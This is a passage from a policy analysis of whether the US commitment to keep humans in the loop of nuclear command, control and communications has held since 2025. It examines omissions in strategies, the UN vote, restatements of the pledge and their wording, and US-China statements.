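Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines, however well they perform. There is also a more practical argument from Pentagon contracting. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Under that rule, the law sets the outer limit on what the department may do with a model. A policy statement that says "should" probably makes nothing unlawful, so it would be hard to tell what limit applies to nuclear launch.

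The Pentagon has replied that it already complies with the guardrails Slotkin wants, according to a press report carried by Newswav. If so, a ban would be redundant, but it would also burden the department very little.

A better objection is that policy needs to stay flexible. Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that policies on autonomy should change more often as threats and technology develop, in testimony quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He was talking about autonomous weapons such as missile interceptors, which may need speed to work. His point also applies to nuclear warning and communications, where Congress expects AI to help and a badly worded ban could keep out a useful safety tool. It is much weaker for the launch decision, since nobody in the Pentagon has publicly asked for a machine to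 make that decision.

The constitutional objection to banning AI from launching nuclear weapons is that the President is commander in chief and Congress may not direct how he fights a war. But Congress controls military spending and makes rules for the armed forces, and it recently set a minimum number of land-based missiles by statute. A ban would leave the President free to order any strike he could order before, and would only require people to carry it out. On that view, the ban protects his authority from being taken over by a machine.

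The objection has force in one situation, where a President fears that a first strike would kill the country's leaders and wants an automatic system to retaliate, like the Soviet Perimeter. A ban would take that choice away from him, and he could claim that Congress had intruded on his powers as commander in chief. His legal position would be poor, because the Supreme Court has usually treated presidential power as weakest when it defies an explicit statute, an approach that dates from the steel seizure case of 1952. With only Section 1638 in force, his case would be easier to make, because Congress has said what should not happen but has not forbidden it.

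## Where the pledge was left out or refused after January 2025

A President can let the 2022 pledge lapse by no longer repeating it, without formally repealing anything. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has published several strategies on AI and defense that omit the pledge, decided against a new Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), and voted against a United Nations resolution that demands human control of nuclear command systems. Most of this is weak evidence that the policy has changed. The vote is especially weak evidence because the United States joined Britain and France in repeating the pledge when they explained why they had voted no.

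### How much a silence proves

The pledge's absence from a document is evidence of a change in policy only if an administration that had dropped the pledge would be more likely to omit it than one that had kept it. Most documents on AI or defense omit most of the government's policies, so the absence is often weak evidence.

Leaving the pledge out of one document is only weak evidence that it has been dropped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 80 percent sure the pledge still holds, and then a new strategy omits it. An administration that had kept the pledge might leave it out of such a document nine times out of ten, while one that had dropped it would always leave it out. The reader should then be about 78 percent sure. Five such omissions would lower the figure to about 70 percent if they were independent evidence. They aren't, because a preference for short documents could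 explain all five.

Leaving out the pledge is stronger evidence of a change if earlier documents of the same kind included it and the new one discusses the role of people in nuclear command. The evidence is strongest if other wording has replaced the pledge. For example, a new Nuclear Posture Review that discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications and promised only "appropriate" human judgment would be strong evidence of a change.

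American diplomats prepared the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, for the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In its passage on military AI, they described the United States as the "global gold standard" for responsible use, but they did not mention human control of nuclear weapons anywhere in the statement. The omission did not mean that the United States had abandoned the pledge, since it joined two allies in repeating it to the same committee four days later.

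### The orders and strategies on AI

President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI made American dominance in AI the government's goal and required officials to write an action plan. It does not deal with nuclear command, but neither did President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had just revoked and which left military AI to a separate memorandum. The omission is therefore almost no evidence about whether the pledge has held.

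The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a little closer to the subject because it calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster. But it is mainly a plan for industry, infrastructure and exports, and it discusses nuclear weapons as something AI might help others build. No earlier plan of this kind included the pledge either.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 deserves more attention because it is entirely about military AI and comes from the department that runs most of NC3. It came with Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule for vendors. A skeptic could say that this rule has replaced the pledge, so that the Pentagon now considers only what the law allows, and Section 1638 allows a lot.

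However, the rule limits only what a vendor can refuse. The Pentagon could still hold itself to the 2022 pledge while stopping a company from writing the same commitment into a contract. Earlier Pentagon AI strategies do not seem to have included the pledge either, so its absence from this one is a reason to ask questions in a hearing, but little more.

### The October 2024 framework

Rescinding an existing rule would be far better evidence that the Trump administration had abandoned the pledge than leaving the pledge out of a new strategy, and the administration had a rule it could have rescinded. In October 2024 the Biden White House made the pledge an instruction to government agencies in a framework on AI in national security, issued with a presidential memorandum. Among other uses of AI, the framework prohibited removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing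 the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether this instruction still applies. Trump's January 2025 order did not cancel the framework by name. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order, which had called for the memorandum, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The nuclear clause seems unlikely to conflict with that policy. But the framework also contained many rules on testing and oversight that officials might have considered a burden, and if they rescinded the whole document, the nuclear clause no longer applies.

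The Arms Control Association's July 2026 list of American commitments omits the framework, but this is only weak evidence because the list has other gaps. Anyone in Congress who wants to know whether the pledge still binds program managers as well as diplomats could start by asking about the framework.

### The national security and defense strategies

Neither the National Security Strategy of 2025 nor the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 appears to repeat the pledge, though both briefly discuss nuclear weapons. Both call for a robust, credible and modern deterrent, according to *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The defense strategy also emphasizes "escalation management", which means keeping a limited war from growing into a larger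 one. CSIS found the defense strategy "relatively light on details" about nuclear posture.

The pledge's omission from the 2026 defense strategy is less significant than a comparison with 2022 first suggests. In 2022 the Pentagon published its defense strategy and the NPR in a single volume, but the pledge was in the NPR, not in the strategy itself. There was no NPR in 2026.

The same strategy also omits an explicit commitment to extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons, on which dozens of governments rely. CSIS calls this a "prominent omission". It could have been a blunder or a deliberate signal. Officials then restated the commitment several times, and Under Secretary of Defense Elbridge Colby told NATO defense ministers that the United States would continue to provide its extended nuclear deterrent. If this larger promise could be left out without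 any intent to end it, a sentence about humans in the loop could easily have been left out in the same way.

The parallel with extended deterrence is limited, because allies complain loudly when US officials forget to mention it, and the officials then have to clarify. Nobody puts comparable pressure on them over human control, so an accidental omission could last for years.

| Document | Did an earlier document of the kind carry the pledge? | Did it discuss people's role in nuclear command? | Did other wording replace the pledge? | Weight of the silence |
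|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2025 | No | No | No | Almost none |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No close predecessor | No | No | Very little |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Apparently not | Apparently not | No | Very little |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Only in the NPR bound with it | Apparently not | No | Little |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Arguably, through "any lawful use" | Some |

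### The missing Nuclear Posture Review

Colby, who runs the Pentagon's policy office, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 March 2026 that he did not think the department planned "a kind of formal nuclear posture review". He also called "the declaratory policy and so forth from the first Trump term" very good, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The magazine took him to mean that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was sufficient. That review very probably contains no promise to keep a human in the loop, so a return to it could mean that the 2022 sentence has lapsed.

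That reads too much into the remark. The declaratory policy in the 2018 review was to consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks. The 2022 review did not put the pledge under declaratory policy. The administration could therefore restore all of the 2018 policy on when to use nuclear weapons and still keep the 2022 rule on human involvement. The words "and so forth" could cover almost anything, but they are weak evidence that a commitment has ended.

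Colby probably had another difference in mind. The Biden review set a goal of moving toward declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, a limit the 2018 review had deliberately avoided. The two reviews are otherwise similar, and Liang (2026) points out in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that both kept the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

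Colby's praise for an older text at a hearing did not replace the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which stands until the Pentagon publishes a new one. The administration could disregard the 2022 review without saying so, but it repeated the pledge in a national report in May 2026, two months after Colby's testimony. It had no reason to do that if he had meant to drop the pledge.

The decision not to write a new Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) still makes continuity harder to judge. A new NPR was the one document where leaving out the pledge would have meant a lot, because the previous NPR included it and a new one would have had to discuss nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). By not writing one, the administration avoided the clearest occasion to either confirm the pledge or be seen dropping it.

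### The nuclear strategy review

The Pentagon is doing a less formal review instead. On 5 March Colby told the House Armed Services Committee, "We're actually thinking about a nuclear strategy", and said it would concentrate on a few problems he could not discuss in public. On 5 August he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the work at a conference in Omaha. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby called it "a review or sort of relook at the employment guidance" and said the Pentagon would not publish it.

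The previews were about weapons and targets. Colby wants more "rational" limited options for a regional war with China or Russia, which probably means more short-range, low-yield nuclear weapons. NBC News reported that the review would also put less weight on damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Correll spoke of "expanding options" for the President and giving him "decision space". Both men said declaratory policy would not change.

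None of the published accounts of the previews mentions AI. Neither does the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a critique by two of its staff that attacks the emphasis on tactical weapons. The association follows AI in nuclear command closely, so its staff would probably have raised any hint that the review was loosening human control. The omission is mild evidence that the officials gave no such hint. It reveals little about the review itself, since the officials were speaking publicly about a secret document and had come to talk about something else.

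The review could still affect the pledge. Colby explained that the employment guidance concerns the responsibilities of Strategic Command's commander and the authorities of the Secretary of Defense. A rule about which steps need a person would belong in such guidance, and a revision could add, keep or delete it without the public knowing. The emphasis on limited options also makes case B, software that drafts strike options, more relevant. A President who wants many small options, adjusted as a regional war develops, gives planners a reason to produce them quickly with software. Nobody has said publicly that the Pentagon plans to do this as part of the review.

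By law, Congress should get an advance report on changes to the guidance, although the Arms Control Association (2026) expects the description may remain muted. The review was still going on when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Nuclear Review Draws Scrutiny Over Expanded Options* appeared, some time after the Omaha conference. The test for silence can't be applied to the guidance itself, because the earlier versions are secret too.

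### What the UN resolution demanded

The most direct refusal came at the United Nations, where the United States voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico proposed the resolution in the autumn of 2025, and the First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates this vote to 6 November in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), but governments were already explaining how they had voted on 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

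The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. The resolution is not binding, since the Assembly can only recommend such measures. It also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into operation. Those policies should ensure that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states should voluntarily tell international forums how they implement these measures, as far as their security allows.

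For most of the four test cases, this requires no more than the United States had already promised, and sometimes less. It clearly rules out case D, a launch without a President's order. For case A, filtering warning data, and case C, relaying the order, it requires "control and oversight" of the systems. A government could argue that having a person watch the software, with the power to stop it, is enough. The 2022 pledge is harder to satisfy because it requires a human in the loop for every critical action.

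The resolution asks for more openness than the pledge does. The United States has never said publicly which actions in NC3 count as critical or how it keeps a person involved in each one. To comply fully, it would have to publish at least some of that information and discuss it in forums that include states that want to abolish nuclear weapons.

The preamble notes the commitment by France and Britain to human involvement in "informing and executing" their decisions. For the United States, it cites only the narrower affirmation that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, although the United States had made the same commitment as France and Britain in a joint 2022 paper. Mexico's diplomats may have doubted that the Trump administration still stood by the fuller wording, or they may just have wanted to avoid naming Washington twice. The United States made its position clear before the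 Assembly adopted the text.

### Why the United States voted no

On 31 October, France's delegate spoke for all three Western nuclear powers. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they could not support the resolution because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement, using the 2022 wording with both "informing" and "executing". The United States gave no reason of its own. Its delegate spoke on 3 November and, for the resolutions that the American statement did not cover, referred the committee to the joint explanation, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

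The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution acknowledges that AI could help verify disarmament, but it doesn't mention better warning or fewer false alarms, the uses that matter most to governments with nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but thought the text neglected what is special about human control in the nuclear field and could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

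Still, an unbalanced text is usually a reason to abstain, as Japan did. The three governments didn't explain why they voted against it instead, but there is a clue in the separate votes, which delegations can request on single paragraphs they dislike. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records only two for this resolution, one on the preamble's warning about AI's technical flaws, such as hallucinations, and one on putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. No delegation forced a separate vote on the demand for human control. The record doesn't show which of the four states that asked for votes (the three Western powers and Russia) objected to which paragraph, but the pattern suggests that opponents minded the description of AI and the prospect of a yearly debate more than the demand itself.

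The three powers also often oppose nuclear resolutions whose premise they accept. In the same explanation, they acknowledged the devastation a nuclear war would bring, then gave their reasons for not supporting five other texts. One objection was that those texts implied that any use of nuclear weapons would have such consequences. A vote against the AI resolution fits this pattern. Britain and France also voted against it, and nobody takes their votes as proof that they want machines to launch their missiles.

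The reaffirmation seems to have been more than diplomatic politeness to soften an unpopular vote, because the Trump administration was willing to break with old positions that week. The United States cast the committee's only vote against the yearly resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, and its delegate explained that several paragraphs conflicted with US policy or concerned matters under policy review. The administration could have said the same about human control or stayed out of the joint statement, but it endorsed the older and more demanding version of the promise.

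### Refusing the forum

American opposition to UN work on AI extends well beyond this resolution, and here the change of administration did make a difference. In 2024 the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to Klare, the American delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. In its 27 October statement, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and argued that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Newsday reported that only the United States and Paraguay opposed the creation of a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI.

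Comparing these votes with those of America's allies helps to separate two motives.

| Subject of the vote in the General Assembly | For–against–abstaining | United States | France and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Did not vote against or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 117–2–2 | Against | Did not vote against or abstain |

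Britain and France opposed only the text on nuclear command. They let the UN discuss military AI and study the technology, so they evidently had no objection to the UN as a forum. The United States shared their objection to the text and also disliked any UN role in AI. Either reason would have been enough for a "no" vote, so the vote on nuclear command systems is poor evidence of a change under Trump. A Biden administration might also have joined these allies in voting against it, even though it had supported the general resolution a year earlier.

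In 2025 the United States kept its own pledge but did less to spread it. Between 2022 and 2024 it had tried to get other governments to adopt its wording on nuclear weapons, first in The Hague and then in Seoul. In 2025 it opposed the first attempt to write human control of nuclear command into a General Assembly resolution. It also declined an invitation to explain how the pledge works in practice, which may make the pledge less reassuring to other governments. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state, not only the United States, either opposed the resolution or abstained.

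The United States showed the same resistance to outside rules in talks on conventional weapons in November 2026. Around 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The conference ended with a promise of further discussions. These talks were not about nuclear weapons, and a drone that picks its own targets would not violate the 2022 pledge. But the US opposition makes it less likely that Washington would accept a binding international rule on nuclear command, whatever its own policy is.

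The 2025 resolution also put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. American opposition to a successor resolution would not be surprising and would reveal little about the pledge, but the explanation of vote would reveal far more. If Britain and France repeated the sentence on informing and executing and the United States did not join them, the omission would meet every part of the test for silence, because the United States had used those words a year earlier in the same committee and on the same subject.

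## Where the pledge was repeated, and how the wording changed

American officials repeated the pledge at least four times between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, so the case for continuity rests on explicit statements rather than silence. But the wording varied. Diplomats used the full 2022 formula in October. In February, a Pentagon official promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The government's report to a treaty conference that spring still covered informing and executing the President's decisions, but it dropped the words "all actions critical to". It is hard to say whether that report reaffirmed the pledge, repeating it in substance, or restated it, keeping the subject but changing the scope or wording.

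### October 2025: the full wording

On 31 October 2025, France's delegate read out a joint explanation of vote that nearly copied the three Western powers' 2022 promise. In the 2022 paper, which the United Nations circulated, the governments cited "long-standing policy". In 2025 this became a "long-standing commitment", and the plural "weapons" became singular. The wording between those two changes is identical.

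The 2022 paper also mentioned procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The three governments did not repeat that part, and had little reason to, since they were explaining a vote on AI. But the sentence they did repeat does not require that a President have time to think.

The United States then made the promise in its own name, according to the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. The article quotes a reply by the acting American representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The representative wanted to make the commitment "very clear" and repeated the sentence from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), including "all actions critical" and "initiate and terminate", but without its opening words, "in all cases". The representative also reaffirmed the promise made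 with Britain and France.

Delegations use a right of reply to answer another delegation, so somebody had probably questioned the American position. If so, the representative chose the more demanding wording under pressure, although the narrower wording that Biden and Xi had agreed on was available. The encyclopedia article isn't fully reliable. It says that Congress enacted "this same language" in Section 1638, but the law omits "informing". The quotation is probably accurate, though, because it is specific, the article attributes it to the US mission in Geneva, and it matches the joint explanation.

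In its explanation of vote on the nuclear resolutions that week, the American delegation argued that disarmament did not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It nevertheless joined a joint statement on human control.

### February 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's own assurance came during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to deploy Claude across the military, but it objected to its models being used for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday, 27 February, to drop its restrictions. Chief executive Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that by then Anthropic was the only one of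 the Pentagon's main AI contractors not supplying a new internal military network.

Nuclear weapons came into the dispute through a hypothetical question. In early December, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and its models could stop them. In The Washington Post's version, summarized in Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike*, the question was about a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. A defense official told the Post that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

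The argument was therefore about shooting down an enemy's missile. In these accounts, the Pentagon never asked to use Claude to decide whether to launch American nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not accuse it of wanting to.

A senior defense official nevertheless told the Post, in a statement that *Nuclear command and control* quotes, that it was still department policy to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official also said that the Pentagon was not considering any policy that would "put this decision in the hands of AI".

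The second sentence goes beyond the 2022 pledge because it describes what the Pentagon was considering as well as its policy. A false statement would have been risky, since a leaked proposal would have exposed it. But the official's assurance applied only to February. In March, Colby told Congress that the department was thinking about a new nuclear strategy, and the assurance does not cover whatever that work produced.

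The first sentence is much narrower than the pledge. It covers the decision whether to use nuclear weapons but omits the work of informing that decision and carrying it out. Perhaps the official mentioned only the decision because the reporter asked only about that. Landymore reports that Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative objected in the same newspaper that having a person in the loop doesn't determine how far AI will affect what that person decides.

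The Pentagon had a motive to sound reassuring, since it was demanding that a company give up its safeguards. But the statement also fits the public position of its spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". That position leaves room for the Pentagon to keep its own limit on nuclear use, but anyone relying on the February statement has to trust the Pentagon to enforce it.

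### The national report of spring 2026

The most formal repetition is in the American national report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Governments use these reports to tell the treaty's other members how they are carrying out their obligations. The Arms Control Association dates the American report to May 2026, but it was almost certainly out by 30 April, in the first week of the conference and about eight weeks after Colby told senators that he did not expect a formal NPR. On 1 May Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a conference committee that the government had "recently released" the report and had held a side event about it the day before (United States, 2026).

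Yeaw presented the national report as a sign of openness. He also said the United States publishes its nuclear policies in the 2026 National Defense Strategy and the National Security Strategy, but neither strategy appears to contain the pledge. Of the three documents, only the national report is known to repeat it.

On 29 April, in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) had asked for "interactive discussion of national reports" involving all five recognized nuclear powers. An administration that wanted to let the pledge lapse quietly is unlikely to have put it in a report it was inviting other governments to question. Yeaw mentioned neither AI nor human control in either speech, but this is very weak evidence against continuity, because he spent much of his time on China, Russia and arms control, and a speech is too short to repeat everything in a report.

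France and Russia also addressed human control in their reports. France referred back to the three-power commitment of 2022. Russia promised that human involvement and judgment would play a "decisive role", in the Arms Control Association's unofficial translation. The American sentence is easier to apply than the Russian one because it specifies informing and executing decisions, and unlike the French one, it does not rely only on the 2022 text.

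*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without agreement on its eight-page draft outcome. This did not affect the American pledge, because the pledge did not require anyone else's consent.

### Phrase by phrase

The sentence in the national report is close to the one in the 2022 NPR, but somebody rewrote it.

| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | 2026 national report | Does the change matter? |
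|---|---|---|
| "In all cases", as an opening | "in all cases", between dashes | No, both rule out exceptions |
| "maintain" | "retain" | Almost certainly not |
| A human "in the loop" | A human "in the loop" | No change |
| "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "informing and executing" | It could matter a great deal |
| "decisions by the President" | "the President's decisions" | No |
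| "initiate and terminate" | "initiate or terminate" | Slightly clearer |

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet omits the opening of the 2022 sentence, so a reader comparing the two sentences there would think the Trump administration had added "in all cases". ChinaTalk quotes the opening too, and with it the two texts are equally firm on this point.

Both "maintain" and "retain" assume that humans already have a role in the process. "Maintain" can also mean keeping something in working order, while "retain" only means not getting rid of it, but it is hard to imagine a Pentagon official using this distinction to defend a new system.

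The change from "and" to "or" probably fixes slightly awkward wording. A very literal reader could take "initiate and terminate" to mean decisions that do both at once. With "or", a decision to start and a decision to stop each count separately. Neither version makes clear whether it covers later strikes in the same war.

The only serious change is the omission of "all actions critical to", which could either strengthen or weaken the pledge. The word "critical" had limited the pledge, since the Pentagon could decide that a step was not critical and automate it. Without that word, the pledge could cover every part of informing the President and carrying out his order. The government can't mean this, because warning is already partly automatic.

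The more workable reading is looser. A human in the loop authorizes a particular action, so the phrase has to refer to one. In the 2022 sentence, it referred to every critical action. An engineer could in principle list the steps in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mark the critical ones and check that each has a person. The 2026 sentence refers only to informing and executing, two long processes with dozens of steps, so one person somewhere in each process might be enough to satisfy it.

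### The four test cases under both sentences

The looser reading changes some of the test cases much more than others.

In case A, software filters warning data before a person sees it. The 2022 wording is hard to reconcile with a filter that deletes tracks automatically. Under the 2026 wording, the Pentagon could argue that a human was still in the loop for informing the President, because the warning officers and the commander of NORAD would judge whether an attack was under way. However, they would see only the tracks that the filter had left. The practical difference between the two wordings may be small, because the drafters of the 2022 sentence would probably have accepted a filter whose mistakes others could still catch.

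In case B, software drafts strike options, which both wordings allow in peacetime. In a crisis, the 2022 wording requires somebody to examine a new option before it reaches the President. Under the 2026 wording, an officer reading the option out to him might be enough. If the software put an option directly on the President's screen, the Pentagon would have trouble defending that under either wording, although under the 2026 wording it could argue that officers were still briefing him on everything else.

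The two wordings differ most in Case C, in which software relays the President's order. The 2022 wording requires a person at each critical step. Under the looser reading of the 2026 sentence, the missile crews who turn their keys could count as the human in the loop for executing the order, and software could handle every step between the President speaking the order and the crews opening their safes. If a forged or garbled order reached the crews, they could check its codes but not whether the President had given it.

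The same difference affects Vaddi's "option 1A", in which autonomous systems find and strike their own targets after the President has approved a general option. In 2022 the government appeared to promise that a human would be involved in the strike itself, but under the 2026 sentence it could say that the officer who released the systems was the human involved.

Section 1638 still protects the relaying of orders to some extent, and the Trump administration can't change the statute by rewriting a report. But the law doesn't require a person at every step, so it only partly makes up for the missing words.

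Neither sentence directly forbids Case D, a launch without a President's order. The February statement to the Post addresses this case better, though it is the narrowest of the four. The official said that the decision whether to use nuclear weapons always involves a human, and a machine that launched by itself would have made that decision without one.

### Careless shortening or a weaker promise

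There are good reasons to read the national report as a full reaffirmation. American diplomats had used the longer formula about six months earlier, and no official has said publicly since then that the policy has changed. The new wording also keeps the most demanding parts of the sentence, "informing" and "in all cases". An official who wanted more freedom to use AI in warning and planning would have cut the first or weakened the second before changing anything else. The Arms Control Association, which follows the subject closely, describes the report as reaffirming the policy.

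Diplomats also shorten agreed phrases without meaning much by it, so a dropped phrase is not necessarily a change of policy. In the October reply, the American representative described the promise made with Britain and France as one of "human control", not "human control and involvement". The representative also left out "in all cases", but the phrase was back in the national report within half a year.

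On the other hand, copying the old sentence would have been easier. Several offices, including the Pentagon's, normally review what a report to a treaty conference says about the use of nuclear weapons, and somebody in one of them either preferred the shorter text or failed to notice the difference. The missing words were also the only part of the pledge that an outsider could check an individual step against. They may become inconvenient as the Pentagon modernizes NC3. That would be a motive for dropping them, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on it.

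The drafters' intention may not matter much. Officials answering questions about AI and nuclear weapons usually look up the latest approved language, so the shorter sentence could spread because it is newer. In a few years, a program manager could quote it to defend a fully automated message system, even if the drafters thought they were repeating the 2022 pledge.

The wording seems more likely to have been shortened through carelessness or for style. As far as anyone can tell, the administration meant to repeat the pledge, and its version still promises more than Biden and Xi did. But the scope is less definite than before. A member of Congress who wants to hold the Pentagon to its promise should quote the 2022 sentence and ask whether "all actions critical" still applies.

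### How much authority each statement has

These statements do not carry equal weight, and the text that would matter most is secret.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Covers informing and executing? |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential guidance on nuclear employment | The President | Unknown |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The Department of Defense under Biden | Yes, for all critical actions |
| National report, spring 2026 | The US government, to the other NPT members | Yes, in general terms |
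| Joint explanation, October 2025 | The US, British and French governments | Yes, for all critical actions |
| American reply, October 2025 | The acting representative to the Conference on Disarmament | Yes, for all critical actions |
| Statement to the Post, February 2026 | An unnamed senior defense official | No, only the decision on use |

The President's guidance comes first because commanders and planners have to follow it. The others tell the public or foreign governments what the policy is. A national report describes policy and gives no orders, so its shorter wording could not by itself amend the 2022 NPR, which the Pentagon has not replaced. This supports the case for full continuity. Unless the secret guidance has changed, the longer sentence should still be the policy, and the 2026 sentence a summary of it.

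The national report carries more weight than the October statements because it is a considered written account of American policy, and Yeaw defended it publicly. The joint explanation's passage on AI was only a few lines in a speech about nine draft resolutions, but two allies backed it and would notice if Washington later denied having said it. The American reply was probably drafted quickly and is useful mainly for its wording.

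The February official's statement ranks last because the official is unnamed and can't be summoned to a hearing, and the Pentagon could disown the remark. Yet it is the only one of the four statements made since January 2025 that came directly from the department that runs most of NC3. The other three came from diplomats, who don't design warning software or write launch procedures. So despite its weak authority and narrow scope, the February statement adds something that another diplomatic text would not.

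The statements are also more convincing because they came from different offices in different circumstances. A diplomat affirmed human control while defending a vote, a Pentagon official did so in a dispute with a contractor, and a treaty report affirmed it too. The diplomats may have worked from the same talking points, so their three statements are not fully independent. Even so, it would be strange for the State Department and the Pentagon to keep repeating a policy that the administration had abandoned.

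The national report is the latest American statement on the Arms Control Association's list, which its staff last reviewed in July 2026. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning to revise the nuclear employment guidance, which outranks all the other texts. The four statements came before officials previewed those revisions, so they are good evidence of the policy up to spring 2026 but much weaker evidence of what the new guidance will require.

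## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, from Lima to Shenzhen

China is the only rival power that has joined the United States in promising human control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made that promise in Lima in November 2024, in a single sentence about the decision to use them. President Trump has met Xi four times since October 2025, and they do not seem to have repeated that sentence in public. After the fourth meeting, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions generally. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is mostly one television interview.

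### How the Lima sentence came about

Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Vaddi recalls on ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for "a couple of years" to get China to say something like the 2022 pledge. McGuire considers the result unusual because Chinese officials are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy".

The sentence apparently came out of preparations for the summit, not the two governments' specialist talks on nuclear arms and AI. According to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024), official nuclear arms talks had resumed briefly and then stalled, and the first formal AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, probably did not touch on nuclear decisions. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser,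 whether China's position had moved. Sullivan replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside, the leaders' summit in California a year earlier, and left the press "to fill in the gaps".

The reporter had good reason to ask, because two months earlier China had declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. Sullivan refused to speak for the Chinese side. The Lima sentence, which Vaddi calls "much simpler, less expansive", covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers informing and executing that decision. The narrower scope may have made the sentence acceptable to Beijing. Xi may also have preferred to make a promise alongside the American President rather than sign a conference paper that other governments had drafted.

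### Two readouts and an overview

Biden and Xi signed nothing in Lima. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout, and a Chinese spokesperson added an overview a few hours later.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both leaders "affirmed the need" | Both leaders "stressed the need" | Both leaders "affirmed the need" |
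| Care in developing military AI | Included | Missing | Included |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems | Included | Missing | Included |

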